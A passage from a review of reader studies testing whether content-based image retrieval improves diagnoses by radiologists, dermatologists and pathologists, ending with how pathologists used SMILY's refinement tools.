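The abstract gives a larger improvement, from 35.7% to 53.6%, but this compares the first reading of one set of patients with the last reading of the other, and the second set may have been easier. Even this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.302), so the data do not establish the paper's conclusion that the software improves residents' accuracy.

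### Different scans with and without the tool

Researchers can avoid the problem of repetition by never showing a reader the same scan twice. In *Impact of a content-based image retrieval system on the interpretation*, Röhrich, Heidinger and colleagues (2022) in Vienna divided 108 CTs among four residents and four attending radiologists, none of them chest specialists. Each read 27 scans without the retrieval tool and 27 others with it. Two readers diagnosed each scan without the tool, and two others did so with it. They could use books and websites in both phases.

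The tool was a prototype from contextflow, a company the paper lists among its authors' affiliations. The reader drew a box on the scan, and the software searched 6,542 CTs for similar tissue. Experts had labelled the archive with 19 patterns, such as honeycombing. The cases did not yet come with diagnoses, so readers couldn't copy the diagnosis of the nearest case, as they could in Seoul. Instead, they received a list of diseases that can cause the pattern, with links to their pages on Radiopaedia, a free website of radiology articles and cases.

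Röhrich and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 34.7% without the tool and 42.2% with it, but these figures cover only the readings in which the radiologist looked something up. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.083). Across all readings, 44.9% of diagnoses were correct without the tool (97 of 216) and 46.7% with it (100 of 214).

Accuracy also rose in the readings without lookup, from 52.9% to 58.3%. Accuracy could rise more in both groups, with and without lookup, than overall because the radiologists used the tool for cases they would otherwise have answered from memory. They looked something up in 95 readings when the tool was unavailable and in 154 when it was available.

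A radiologist's accuracy can rise both on cases she answers from memory and on cases she looks up, even if the retrieval tool changes none of her diagnoses. In a hypothetical example, she answers ten cases from memory and gets eight right, then looks up ten harder ones and gets four right. Once she has the tool, she also looks up five of the cases she would have answered from memory and gets three of them right, just as she would have without it. Her accuracy from memory rises from 80% to 100% (five out of five), and her accuracy with a lookup rises from 40% to 47% (seven out of 15). Her total is still 12 correct answers out of 20.

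Another weakness of the Vienna study is that all eight radiologists started without the tool, and the pandemic delayed the second phase until 9 to 15 months later. The experience they gained in between should have improved their results with the tool, so the tool's own effect was probably even smaller than the measured gain of 1.8 percentage points.

### The orbital MRI study

The study with the most participants, and in several respects the best design, is *Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions* (Rumberger, Lim and colleagues, 2025). Masses in the eye and the orbit, the bony socket around it, are rare and varied, and few radiologists specialise in them. The study recruited 36 radiologists at the Charité hospital in Berlin, 28 of whom had little or no experience with orbital MRI.

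Each radiologist diagnosed eight patients, four with the search tool and four without it. Half of the radiologists had the tool for the first four patients and the other half for the last four, so practice during the session favoured neither condition. The 48 test patients had 20 diseases. Six radiologists read each case, and none read the same case twice. They wrote their diagnoses in their own words, and a specialist who didn't know whether they had used the tool judged whether each diagnosis would have led to the right treatment.

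Radiologists searched by opening the MRI slice that best showed the mass and clicking a button in the hospital's usual viewing software. The tool displayed cases from an archive of 77 diseases, with the most similar diseases first. Radiologists could also use Radiopaedia, Google and other references throughout.

Radiologists got 106 of 144 diagnoses right (73.6%) when the tool was available and 91 of 144 (63.2%) when it was not. This gain of ten percentage points is the fairest estimate in the study, because the researchers decided which cases a radiologist would read with the tool. The p-value was 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, so a couple of different answers could have made the result non-significant.

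Rumberger's team gives more weight to a comparison based on which aids the radiologists chose to use. Radiologists were right in 57 of 102 readings (55.9%) when they used only the usual references, 72 of 102 (70.6%) when they used only the search tool, and 25 of 30 (83.3%) when they used both. These differences are larger, but the groups contain different kinds of cases, as in Vienna.

In 54 readings, the radiologists consulted nothing, which they generally did only when they recognised the disease at once. They got 80% of these right. The team excluded these readings from the comparison because they were unusually easy. However, 43 of them came from the condition with only the usual references and 11 from the condition with the search tool, so the exclusion removed many more easy cases from the first condition. The team's statistical model adjusts for scan difficulty and reader skill, but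 not for whether a particular reader recognised a particular disease.

The 83.3% for using both is especially uncertain. It comes from only 30 readings, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 66% to 93%, even assuming the readings are independent. Residents made 21 of these readings, and they also outperformed their senior colleagues when using the usual references. Radiologists who consult a second source may also be more thorough. Checking a retrieved case against an article could plausibly improve the diagnosis, but testing this would require assigning readers to do it.

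The benefit was uneven. Average accuracy was higher with the tool for 21 of the 48 cases, unchanged for 18 and lower for nine. In three of those nine, correct diagnoses fell from two out of three to none. Fifteen radiologists did better with the tool, 16 did equally well and five did worse, although a single answer can change a score based on four cases.

The clearest improvement was in cases that the radiologists rated as easy, from 19 of 29 correct with the usual references to 31 of 34 with the search tool alone. For hard cases, the number correct rose only from 30 of 53 to 31 of 50. The tool may help least where radiologists most need it, although they rated difficulty after making their diagnosis, and a convincing match could have made a hard case seem easy.

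### How the designs compare

The table shows each study's overall result when the tool was available or required, so the Vienna and Berlin figures include every reading. The Emory figures cover only the set that the residents read first without the tool.

| Study | Readers | Test scans | Archive | Same scans read twice? | References allowed without the tool? | Correct without and with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
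| Pogarell and colleagues | 3 students | 50 | 79 diseases | Yes, 2 months apart | No | 30.0%, 85.3% |
| Pogarell and colleagues | 3 residents | The same 50 | 79 diseases | Yes, 2 months apart | No | 60.7%, 93.3% |
| Haubold and colleagues | 5 residents | 50 | 69 diseases | Yes, at least 3 months apart | No | 18.4%, 33.6% |
| Choe and colleagues | 8, from several specialties | 80 | 4 diseases | Yes, 2 weeks apart | Yes | 46.1%, 60.9% |
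| Emory study | 2 residents | 14 | 78 diseases | Yes, 6 weeks apart | Yes | 35.7%, 46.4% |
| Röhrich and colleagues | 4 residents, 4 attending radiologists | 108 | 19 patterns | No | Yes | 44.9%, 46.7% |
| Rumberger and colleagues | 36 radiologists | 48 | 77 diseases | No | Yes | 63.2%, 73.6% |

The entry on references for Choe's study follows Rumberger and colleagues, who classify it as comparing the search with the usual resources. Gains range from about 2 to 15 percentage points in studies where readers had such resources, and from 15 to 55 where they had none. The tests differ too much for access to references alone to explain this difference, but it is what one would expect if a search partly replaces a reference book.

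Only the Vienna and Berlin studies avoided repeated readings, and of the two, only the Berlin study balanced the order. Its main remaining weakness is that the archive contained every disease in the test, so the search could always show cases of the patient's disease. In a clinic, the disease would sometimes be missing from the archive. But because the archive covered 77 diseases and the test only 20, readers could infer far less about the answers from the search results than in Seoul. The archive also included patients from the Charité itself, so the tool may perform worse on another hospital's scans.

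### Reading time

Inspecting retrieved cases adds to reading time, but searching by image can save time if it replaces a slower keyword search. In Essen, where it replaced no other search, the average reading time rose 22%, from 206 seconds per scan to 251. The increase shrank from 77 seconds in the first half of the scans to 13 in the second, as the residents got used to the software.

In Essen, more time with the retrieved cases did not reliably lead to better diagnoses. Most of the increase in time came from one resident, whose average rose from 131 to 325 seconds but who improved least, from 10 correct cases to 11. Two others took almost exactly as long as before, and one of them went from 7 correct cases to 14.

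In Berlin, readings took an average of 260 seconds without the tool and 257 with it. The average barely changed because the radiologists looked something up more often when they had the tool (92% of readings, compared with 70%), but readings with a lookup took less time (272 seconds instead of 336). Rumberger and colleagues also report a 29% reduction in reading time for readers who used only the search tool, compared with those who used only the usual references. That figure has the same bias as the accuracy figures, because it leaves out more of the quick, easy readings from the condition without the tool than from the condition with it.

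Röhrich and colleagues found the largest time saving, 31.3%, using a model that adjusts for whether the radiologist looked something up. The unadjusted average reading time fell by 20%, from 279 seconds to 222. The tool can't have directly caused all of this drop, because the average also fell, from 186 seconds to 115, in readings where the radiologists looked nothing up. Part of that second drop arises because radiologists with the tool looked up some of the slower cases, which removed those cases from the group. The researchers also mention familiarity with the procedure and the wish to finish as possible influences.

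The Emory study measured the time residents spent on the patient's scan separately from the time they spent on research. When they had to use the tool, the median time on the scan fell from 104 seconds to 54, while research rose from 31 seconds to 81. The total did not change significantly. Some of the drop probably came from seeing the scan a second time, but in the set where the tool was optional in both rounds, time on the scan fell only from 88.5 seconds to 70. The residents may therefore have examined the patient's own images less closely because they had other images to look at, which would be a drawback of the tool.

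### Do novices gain more than experts?

The error rate fell by about the same proportion for the students and the residents in Erlangen. The students' rate fell from 70.0% to 14.7%, a reduction of 79%, and the residents' from 39.3% to 6.7%, a reduction of 83%. The students gained more percentage points (55 versus 33), but they had more room to improve, so this difference doesn't necessarily show that novices benefit more.

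The Berlin results show no simple pattern by seniority. The table compares readings made with only the usual references with those made with only the search tool.

| Radiologists in Berlin | Usual references only | Search tool only |
|---|---|---|
| 16 residents | 33 of 53 (62.3%) | 31 of 39 (79.5%) |
| 10 board-certified radiologists | 13 of 22 (59.1%) | 17 of 32 (53.1%) |
| 10 senior radiologists | 11 of 27 (40.7%) | 24 of 31 (77.4%) |

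Only the senior radiologists' gain was statistically significant (p = 0.01), and much of it comes from their unusually poor results with the usual references. The board-certified radiologists did slightly worse with the tool, although the comparison should have favoured it. They answered at least 18 of their 40 cases without consulting anything when the tool was unavailable, compared with at most four of 40 when it was available. Their 22 readings with the usual references were therefore probably among their harder ones. The decline could be due to chance (p = 0.62). Each of these groups had ten radiologists, so a few unusual readers could produce the whole pattern.

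Seniority is also a poor measure of expertise in a rare disease. When Rumberger's team grouped the radiologists by their experience with orbital MRI, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points for those with none, 12 for those with a little and 10 for those with enough. This pattern is consistent with novices gaining more, but none of the three differences was statistically significant. In Vienna, the residents went from 48.1% to 48.6% across all readings and the attending radiologists from 41.7% to 44.9%.

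Few of the readers in these studies specialized in the diseases they were diagnosing. Two of the eight readers in Seoul specialized in chest imaging, and both improved. At Emory, an expert with more than ten years of chest CT experience used the tool for all 28 patients and considered it relevant to the diagnosis in 27. The residents considered it relevant in 32 of the 61 readings in which they used it. The Emory team suggests that less experienced radiologists find it harder to interpret retrieved cases. But the expert never read the scans without the tool, so the study can't show whether it made the expert's diagnoses more accurate.

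## Do dermatologists and pathologists diagnose better with retrieved cases?

In the two radiology studies that never showed a reader the same scan twice, retrieved cases raised the share of correct diagnoses by about 2 percentage points in one and 10 in the other. A much larger experiment with photographs of skin lesions found no gain from retrieved cases, although other advice from the same neural network clearly helped.

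For *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) recruited 302 readers from 41 countries through mailing lists and social media. Just over half were board-certified dermatologists, a quarter were dermatology residents and about an eighth were general practitioners. They worked online through batches of 28 dermatoscopic photographs, four for each of seven diagnoses, including melanoma, basal cell carcinoma, ordinary moles and actinic keratosis, a growth on sun-damaged skin that can turn into cancer.

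Readers diagnosed each photograph unaided, then diagnosed it again with one of four aids. The researchers randomised which aid came with each photograph, so nearly every reader used all four.

| Aid | What the reader saw | Average time to answer | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's probabilities | A percentage for each of the seven diagnoses | 4.6 seconds | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% |
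| Probability of malignancy | A single percentage | 5.2 seconds | No improvement |
| Retrieved images | The four most similar images for each of the seven diagnoses | 16.5 seconds | No improvement |
| Other people's answers | How often earlier human readers had chosen each diagnosis | 4.5 seconds | Improved |

Readers averaged 5.6 seconds without aid, and the retrieved images roughly tripled that time. Readers could enlarge the small images, but they enlarged few, and fewer as the test went on.

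Tschandl and colleagues attribute the result to the effort of using retrieved images. Readers can take an answer directly from a percentage, but they have to compare each retrieved image with the lesion to work out the diagnosis. The probability of malignancy was easy to read, but it didn't help either, because it can't distinguish a melanoma from a basal cell carcinoma. The researchers think it might suit a simpler decision, such as whether to take a biopsy. They also caution that they tested only one form of retrieval and that another, such as one with refinement tools, might work.

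### What the display left out

The choice of images probably mattered as much as the effort. The software showed four images for every diagnosis, however unlikely the network rated it. A reader looking at a mole saw four moles, four melanomas and four examples of each of the other five diagnoses, so they could not simply choose the diagnosis that appeared most often.

An ordinary top-k search would have given readers more information. In 2018, Tschandl's earlier team found that counting the diagnoses among the 16 nearest images identified skin cancer about as well as a classifier did. The 2020 display left out that count, so readers could only compare the images visually. Readers who received the network's percentages, by contrast, could see which diagnosis ranked highest and by how much. They mostly changed their answers to that diagnosis.

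Muramatsu's team had used a similar balanced display for breast masses and found only a tiny gain. The two experiments suggest that readers gain little from comparing images when the labels don't favour an answer. However, the evidence from skin images is weaker than the number of readers implies, because many of them hardly looked at the images. They were volunteers with no patient waiting, and the website was designed mainly for phones and tablets, where 28 small pictures are hard to compare. A dermatologist examining a worrying lesion might look more carefully.

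Readers may also have looked at the wrong part of the images. An analysis showed that the network relied more on the skin around the lesion for actinic keratoses than for other diagnoses. That skin is always sun-damaged, but people concentrating on the lesion often miss this clue. When the researchers pointed out the sun damage to 189 medical students, the students' accuracy on actinic keratoses rose from 32.5% to 47.3%. A retrieved photograph can contain the same clue, but a reader who doesn't know about it may not see why the image was matched.

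The advantage of percentages disappeared when they were wrong. In a follow-up experiment with 155 readers, Tschandl and colleagues altered the network's output for some photographs so that it favoured a random incorrect diagnosis. Readers had a median gain of 9.5% with the genuine percentages and a median loss of 6.3% with the altered ones. The altered percentages made readers at every level of experience do worse, including those with more than ten years.

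The researchers didn't repeat this test with retrieved images, which can neither mislead nor help a reader who ignores them. The result for percentages shows that the most helpful aid in the experiment could also do harm, but it doesn't show that retrieval is safer.

### A large gain in Zurich

*Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation* (Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues, 2023) reports the opposite result from the University Hospital Zurich. The readers were eight residents with one to five years of experience and one specialist in pigmented lesions with more than 25. Each diagnosed a different set of 100 photographs. A day later, they diagnosed the same photographs again, rotated by 180 degrees, with the six most similar archive images beside them. Coloured borders showed the diagnosis of each retrieved image.

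Average accuracy rose from 62.2% to 84.9%, and every reader improved. The specialist went from 85% to 92%. The weakest resident went from 38% to 79%, and the strongest from 80% to 96%. The readers corrected 224 of their 340 errors and changed 20 of their 560 correct answers to wrong ones. Of those 20 wrong answers, 12 matched the majority vote of the retrieved images.

The search is called "saliency-enhanced" because the team trained it with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influenced a network's output. The team first trained a network to diagnose lesions, then calculated a map for every photograph and trained the network further on the photographs and maps together. They did this to make the embeddings depend more on the lesion and less on irrelevant detail.

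The extra training raised the share of the top six images with the correct diagnosis from 65% to 81%, averaged over the seven diagnoses. However, the readers never saw the maps, and none of them used the ordinary search. The reader study therefore can't show how much the maps contributed, or whether seeing them would make doctors trust the results more.

Average confidence rose from 3.11 to 3.86 on a five-point scale. The increase was appropriately larger for correct diagnoses (from 3.35 to 4.03) than for incorrect ones (from 2.72 to 2.90). Some individual changes were worrying, however. For example, one resident's confidence in wrong answers rose from 2.26 to 3.33.

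Kappa also rose, from 0.35 to 0.66. Gassner and colleagues describe this as better agreement between readers, but each reader diagnosed a different set of lesions, so kappa can't measure whether two readers would agree on the same lesion.

### Why the two skin studies disagree

Both teams used seven diagnoses and searched the same public collection of about 10,000 skin images. Unaided accuracy was also nearly the same. The studies differed in most other respects.

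| | Tschandl and colleagues | Gassner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | 302, from 41 countries | 9, from one clinic |
| Test lesions | Equal numbers of each diagnosis | Almost 80% moles |
| Retrieved images | 28, four for each diagnosis | The six most similar |
| Accuracy of a majority vote | No vote possible | 89% |
| Second diagnosis | Immediately after the first | A day later |
| Accuracy with retrieval | No improvement | Rose from 62.2% to 84.9% |

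The display is the most convincing explanation. If five of the six images in Zurich showed moles and one showed a melanoma, the borders gave the reader much the same information as "mole 83%, melanoma 17%" would have, and percentages had helped Tschandl's readers. A Zurich reader who always chose the majority diagnosis among the images would have scored about 89%, four points above the readers' average.

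The readers didn't simply copy the labels, since the specialist and the strongest resident both beat the majority vote on their own sets of lesions. But the other seven readers would have scored better if they had followed the labels every time. As in Choe's study of lung scans, the experiment can't separate the benefit of comparing images from the benefit of reading their labels.

The mix of lesions in Zurich also favoured the search. Almost 80% of the test lesions were moles, so answering "mole" every time would have scored close to 80%, well above the readers' unaided 62%. Of the readers' 340 initial errors, 144 were moles mistaken for melanomas. After dozens of searches that returned mostly moles, a reader might well have become less inclined to diagnose melanoma, even without studying the images. The batches in Tschandl's experiment were balanced, so readers could not have improved their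 scores this way.

With the retrieved images, the number of non-melanoma lesions that readers called melanoma fell from 171 to 81. Readers who make this mistake are often being cautious, which is reasonable when the photograph comes without the patient's history, but the patient may have an unnecessary operation as a result.

In Zurich, the number of missed melanomas fell from 21 to 14 out of 64 when readers used the tool. If it had merely made them less cautious, they would have missed more. This is the study's best evidence that the search helped readers tell melanomas from other lesions. But the difference is seven melanomas, and readers using the tool still missed more than a fifth of all the melanomas.

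Two other differences could have enlarged the Zurich gain. First, all the readers used the tool in the second round, only one day after the first. Second, the nine readers are also authors of the paper, and one of them helped design the study and supervise the analysis. They had more reason than anonymous volunteers to study the retrieved images carefully and to want the tool to succeed.

It is unclear whether Gassner's network was better than Tschandl's. Gassner's majority vote was right 89% of the time, and Tschandl's classifier was right 80% of the time on its own test set. But Gassner's test set consisted mostly of moles, which makes a high score easier to get. A weak network can't explain why Tschandl's retrieved images failed, because seeing the same network's percentages raised readers' accuracy by 13 points.

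### Grading liver cancer and finding metastases

Evidence from pathology is more recent and comes from fewer cases. In the 2026 revision of their paper on PathSearch, Wang and colleagues report a study with four pathologists from three medical centres, who had 3, 5, 6 and 16 years of experience. Each diagnosed 50 slides without PathSearch. A month later, they diagnosed the same slides in a different order, with the five most similar slides to each one for reference.

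Half of the slides showed lymph nodes that might contain breast cancer metastases. The other half showed liver cancers, which the pathologists had to assign to one of four grades based on how abnormal the tumour looked. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 25.

| Pathologist's experience | Liver cancer grade, without and with search | Lymph node metastasis, without and with search |
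|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 11, 18 | 19, 20 |
| 5 years | 12, 23 | 23, 22 |
| 6 years | 14, 18 | 24, 25 |
| 16 years | 14, 22 | 19, 24 |
| All four, out of 100 | 51, 81 | 85, 91 |

Accuracy in grading liver cancer rose from 51% to 81%, and every pathologist improved substantially. For metastases, it rose from 85% to 91%, but five of the six additional correct answers came from the pathologist with 16 years of experience. Average accuracy across the two tasks rose by 18 percentage points, from 68% to 86%. The paper's headline improvement of 26.5% is this gain relative to the starting accuracy.

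The pathologist with five years of experience got one fewer lymph node slide right with the search, which lowered accuracy from 0.92 to 0.88. Chance could easily explain a difference of one slide. But this pathologist also became more confident, as did every other reader on both tasks, so confidence is a poor guide to whether the retrieved slides have helped in a particular case.

The most experienced pathologist, who was the least confident to begin with, had the largest changes in confidence. On lymph nodes, this reader's average confidence rating rose from 4.72 to 6.60, still well below the group's average of 8.87. The initial doubts were justified, since the reader had started with only 19 correct answers.

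The search may have helped so much more with liver grades because grading depends on where a pathologist sets the boundaries between neighbouring categories. Without the search, the four pathologists agreed only slightly better than chance on the liver slides (Fleiss' kappa 0.20). Retrieved slides with known grades can show which boundaries the hospital that supplied them uses. A pathologist who adjusts to those boundaries will score better against the same hospital's reference grades, even if she sees nothing new in the tumour.

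Such an adjustment could still be useful, because patients benefit when two pathologists give the same tumour the same grade. It would be less useful if the hospital's own grading were unusual. Kappa rose to 0.54 with the search, which fits this explanation, but it would also have risen if all four pathologists had followed the same five slides.

Copying is less likely to explain the improvement on lymph nodes. In the full set of 898 slides, a majority vote among the top five retrieved slides was right 84% of the time, about the same as the four pathologists unaided. With the search, the pathologists reached 91%, so they seem to have combined its results with their own reading. Retrieved slides that show metastases might prompt a pathologist to look again for a small tumour she had missed. But rereading the slides a month later could produce some of the same benefit without the search, and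 the study had no group that did this.

The pathologists also rated how relevant the retrieved slides were, which may have led them to examine the slides more closely than they would in routine work. Wang and colleagues report significance tests for the accuracy of the search but none for the pathologists' diagnoses. They acknowledge that four readers and 50 slides are too few to predict the effect in a hospital and call for larger prospective studies.

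### Rare tumours of the mouth

A pathologist might most want a search when she works alone in a small hospital and meets a tumour she has never seen before. A study of oral tumours comes closer to that situation. In *Preclinical Evaluation of an Interactive Image Search System of Oral Pathology*, Herdiantoputri, Komura and colleagues (2025) tested a tool called Luigi-Oral with 28 pathologists, 13 of them specialists in oral pathology. The pathologists worked remotely on ten past cases from two institutions.

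The archive held 54,676 image patches from 603 cases in 85 tumour categories, or about seven cases per category. Pathologists chose which part of the slide to search with and could use the tool interactively. With 85 categories, they couldn't have guessed the answer from the range of diagnoses in the results, as readers in Seoul might have done with only four categories.

Accuracy was 12% higher with the tool when only the pathologist's first diagnosis counted (p = 0.002), and 22% higher when the correct diagnosis could be among the first three (p < 0.001). The search thus seems to have helped pathologists more with listing the right tumour than with ranking it first. Listing it is still useful, because the pathologist can then order the stain or genetic test that would confirm it.

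An earlier paper on the system, *Benchmarking Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval of Oral Tumor Histology*, proposes such a role, with the search as an optional step before the pathologist turns to an atlas, a senior colleague or further tests. The searchable archive then covered only 30 tumour categories, and the later version could suggest many more.

The improvement was larger for tumours with few examples in the archive, which is surprising because a search has fewer chances to find a match for them. The most likely reason is that these tumours are also rare in practice, so pathologists knew them less well and had more to gain from seeing even one good example. Roesel's search of salivary gland tumours showed that a single matching case in the archive is sometimes enough.

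Herdiantoputri and colleagues also looked at why pathologists still made mistakes with the tool. Some had searched with an unsuitable part of the slide. In other cases the tumour had an unusual form that the search handled poorly, or the pathologist needed clinical information that wasn't in the image. Sometimes the search didn't return convincing images to support the correct diagnosis.

The study's main weakness is that it used only ten cases, which can't represent 85 kinds of tumour. Its 28 pathologists give a fairly good picture of how different readers respond, but replacing two or three of the cases with tumours that the search handles badly could change the result considerably.

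Few other developers of pathology search tools have tested whether diagnoses improve. Roesel and colleagues cite the oral study to support their own approach but leave the effect on pathologists to future work. In *Web engine for tumor pathology image retrievals on massive scales*, three pathologists judged the images retrieved for 101 test images by features such as tissue structure and cell shape. That shows whether the matches look right, but the pathologists didn't use them to make a diagnosis.

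### Does the benefit depend on difficulty, experience or the display?

In the PathSearch study, retrieved cases helped pathologists more with liver grading, the harder task, than with lymph nodes, even allowing for the greater room for improvement. They made 61% fewer errors in liver grading and 40% fewer with lymph nodes. The results for rare oral tumours also suggest that retrieval helps more with harder diagnoses. But the radiologists whom Rumberger and colleagues tested in Berlin improved most on the eye and orbital masses they considered easy, and hardly at all on the difficult ones.

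These results are compatible if the cases were difficult for different reasons. A pathologist may struggle because she has rarely seen a tumour or is unsure where one grade ends and the next begins. Retrieved cases can then give her examples to compare with the case in front of her. They are less likely to help when a lesion looks like a different disease, as Muramatsu's team suspected of cancers that look benign. None of the studies sorted its cases by why they were difficult, so this explanation is a guess.

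Less experienced readers do not always gain more from retrieved cases. In Zurich, the specialist gained seven percentage points and the residents between 14 and 41, but the specialist had the highest starting score. In the PathSearch study, the most experienced pathologist gained the most correct answers across the two tasks. In the oral pathology study, both novices and experienced pathologists benefited.

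Tschandl's experiment is large enough to examine experience more closely, though only for percentages. Less experienced readers gained more, but experience accounted for only about 3% of the variation between readers (correlation −0.18). Among experts, confidence in the particular case mattered more. They gained 13.4% when they were unsure of their first diagnosis and nothing when they were sure. The researchers inferred confidence from how quickly a reader answered, which is a rough measure, but the result makes sense because an expert who recognises a lesion at once is usually right.

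The accuracy of the software relative to the reader also matters. HealthDay's *Performance of AI Human Readers Compared for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2026) reports that Julien Anriot and colleagues compared several AI models with doctors. A modern foundation model classified skin lesions better than readers with less than three years of experience, but worse than experts with more than ten. A novice could therefore improve by copying such a model, but an expert would have to recognise when it was wrong. Experts would probably face the same problem with a search built on a similar network whenever the labels on the retrieved cases pointed clearly to one diagnosis.

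Of the three factors, display has the strongest evidence, because only Tschandl's team gave the same readers different aids based on the same network. Readers gained 13 points with one display and none with another. In the other studies, difficulty or experience varied along with the cases, the readers' starting scores or both.

No comparable experiment has tested different ways of showing retrieved cases. Researchers could give one group of dermatologists the six nearest images with their diagnoses, another group an equal number of images for each diagnosis, and a third only the six diagnoses. If the third group did as well as the first, the benefit would come from the diagnoses, and a hospital could get the same benefit more quickly from a classifier's percentage for each diagnosis.

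## How do experts use retrieved cases to test the algorithm and themselves?

Reader studies record what doctors answer with and without retrieved cases, but seldom how they reach the answer. Cai and colleagues looked at this most closely, by watching pathologists work with SMILY, Google's search tool for pathology slides. Besides comparing pictures, the pathologists changed the search to see how the results would change, and used this to look for the software's mistakes and their own.

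### What pathologists and radiologists wanted from a search

Cai's team met three pathologists for an hour about every two weeks over several months, showing them paper cut-outs of search results at first and working software later. The pathologists wanted to see the most similar-looking images from each diagnosis that competed with the one they suspected. For a suspected Gleason grade 3 prostate cancer, they would see the grade 4 cancers that most resemble it. One participant called this a safety net for the question "what else could this look like?" An ordinary top-k search may not show them this, because all its results can share a diagnosis. Tschandl's skin experiment found no benefit from showing images for every diagnosis, but its readers couldn't choose which diagnoses to compare.

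The pathologists also wanted to control which features the search used to judge similarity. A pathologist might care about inflammation at one moment and want the search to ignore it the next. Drawing a box can isolate a feature that lies in one place, such as a single gland, but not one that runs through the whole image, which the pathologists described with words like "sheets" and "silky".

Radiologists had made similar requests several years earlier. *A survey on visual information search behavior and requirements of radiologists* (Markonis, Holzer and colleagues, 2012) questioned 34 radiologists, most of them trained in Austria or Switzerland. Few knew that software could search by image, but when asked to imagine a perfect system, one wanted to circle a region and find more images like it, with a "more like this" function. Of the 23 who suggested additions to current search tools, 17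 wanted a search for similar images. Even more wanted to search by disease or by type of scan.

These radiologists estimated that about a quarter of their image searches failed, most often because the finding was rare, and they typically gave up after around ten minutes. They trusted a retrieved case more if a biopsy had confirmed its diagnosis. About half of them were under 30, so the survey is weaker evidence of how senior radiologists search.

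The same research project built a search engine called Khresmoi, which accepts both keywords and example images. AuntMinnieEurope's *Specialist imaging search tool shows promise* (2015) reports that 11 users found at least one relevant image in 27 of 31 searches (87%), taking 106 seconds on average. The developers compared this with the 75% success rate in the survey. This comparison is loose because survey respondents were recalling everyday searches, while the test users had set tasks with a five-minute limit.

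*Comparing image search behaviour in the ARRS GoldMiner search engine* (2015) analysed 222,005 logged text queries to a public engine for images from medical journals and 18,068 to the internal search at Stanford's hospital. Hospital users entered an average of 3.4 queries per session, against 1.9 on the public site. They also often typed "normal", which was not a frequent term on the public site. The researchers explain that comparing a scan with a normal one is often a first step in clinical work. A similarity search that starts from an image of a diseased lung is unlikely to return a healthy one, so radiologists need a way to request normal images for this comparison.

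Even in a text search, engineers and doctors can disagree about what counts as relevant. In *Testing of the assisting software for radiologists analysing head CT images*, a small trial, the engineers counted a scan as relevant if the search term appeared anywhere in its text, while the radiologists counted it only if the term appeared in the findings or the diagnosis. Elsewhere, the term was often just part of a question about what the patient might have.

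### Three controls for changing a search

SMILY's network turns the query into an embedding of 128 numbers, and the software shows about 15 of the nearest archive images per page. Cai's team added three refinement tools that change the query without changing the network, so the search can respond at once.

The simplest tool is cropping. The pathologist draws a box around a gland, for example, and the software compares only the contents of the box with archive images of a similar size. The network can't process a very long or narrow box, so the software marks in red the area it will actually use, which early users had asked to see.

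With the second tool, the pathologist picks a few search results that show what she is looking for. The software averages their embeddings and searches with the average, ignoring the original query. If she picks two images with embeddings (0.2, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.4), the new query is (0.4, 0.6). This is a form of relevance feedback, but unlike the early radiology systems, it doesn't identify which features the chosen images have in common. Any other features they share also become part of the query.

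The third tool is a set of sliders for medical concepts, such as "fused glands". How far the glands have merged helps pathologists tell grade 3 from grade 4. Each slider moves the query's embedding in a concept direction, along which images tend to show more of the concept.

To learn the direction for fused glands, the team needed some images that pathologists had labelled as showing fused glands and some that didn't show them. A linear classifier then found the flat boundary that best separated the two groups of embeddings. With only two numbers per embedding, this boundary would be a straight line. The concept direction V is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the images with fused glands. Moving the slider up by half a step changes the query q to

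q′ = q + 0.5 V

and the software looks for the images nearest to q′.

Suppose q is (0.2, 0.6) and V is (0.8, −0.2), so that q′ is (0.6, 0.5). The archive holds a grade 3 cancer at (0.1, 0.6) and a grade 4 cancer at (0.7, 0.5). The grade 3 case is 0.10 from q and the grade 4 case is 0.51 from q, so the grade 3 case comes first. The distances from q′ are swapped, so the grade 4 case now comes first even though the patient's tissue hasn't changed.

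Two pathologists labelled 100 images for the concepts. To check how many labels it needed, the team compared directions learned from 20 images with those learned from all the labelled examples, and found a cosine similarity of about 0.9. More labels therefore changed the directions only a little, though this doesn't prove that a direction captures what a pathologist means by the concept.

In an early version, moving the slider towards fewer fused glands sometimes returned images with no glands. The classifier had learned to separate fused glands from a random mix of other images, many of which had no glands. The team fixed this by using images of separate glands for comparison instead, so that the lower end of the slider returned those.

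### Whether the controls did what they promised

Before testing the whole system, Cai's team checked each tool separately. Two pathologists used a seven-point scale to rate how strongly the desired feature appeared in the search results, without knowing which results came from a refined search.

| Tool | Query images | Rating without the tool | Rating with the tool | Feature stronger with the tool |
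|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | 10 | 2.8 | 5.3 | 88% of cases |
| Chosen examples | 40 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 82% of cases |
| Concept slider | The same 40 | 2.6 | 5.4 | 99% of cases |

Chosen examples performed worst, and in 7% of cases they weakened the feature. Either the first results contained no good examples, or the chosen ones showed several features at once.

The team also asked another pathologist to name each concept from the images alone. This pathologist identified most of them, but for fused glands also named three other features, two of which tend to occur with fused glands in real tissue. A slider can therefore change features other than the one it is labeled for. At its highest setting, the fused-gland slider sometimes returned harmless connective tissue whose small dots look like heavily fused glands.

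### Twelve pathologists and six disputed images

In the main study, 12 pathologists with 1 to 20 years of post-training experience each assessed six images of prostate tissue. Cai's team chose images that pathologists had disagreed about. Two were on the border between grades, two had an irrelevant feature larger than the relevant one, and two contained several patterns. Each participant used SMILY for three images and a plain grid of results, ranked by similarity, for the other three.

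| Rating from 1 to 7 | Ranked grid | SMILY with refinement tools |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the images for the diagnosis | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Effort | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Help in thinking through the diagnosis | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Trust: the system is capable | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| Trust: the system is benevolent | 2.6 | 5.8 |
| Would continue to use it in practice | 2.7 | 5.6 |

All these differences were statistically significant, and all 12 pathologists preferred SMILY. They paged through an average of 2.6 further screens of results with the grid, whereas with SMILY they mostly stayed on the first screen and changed the search instead.

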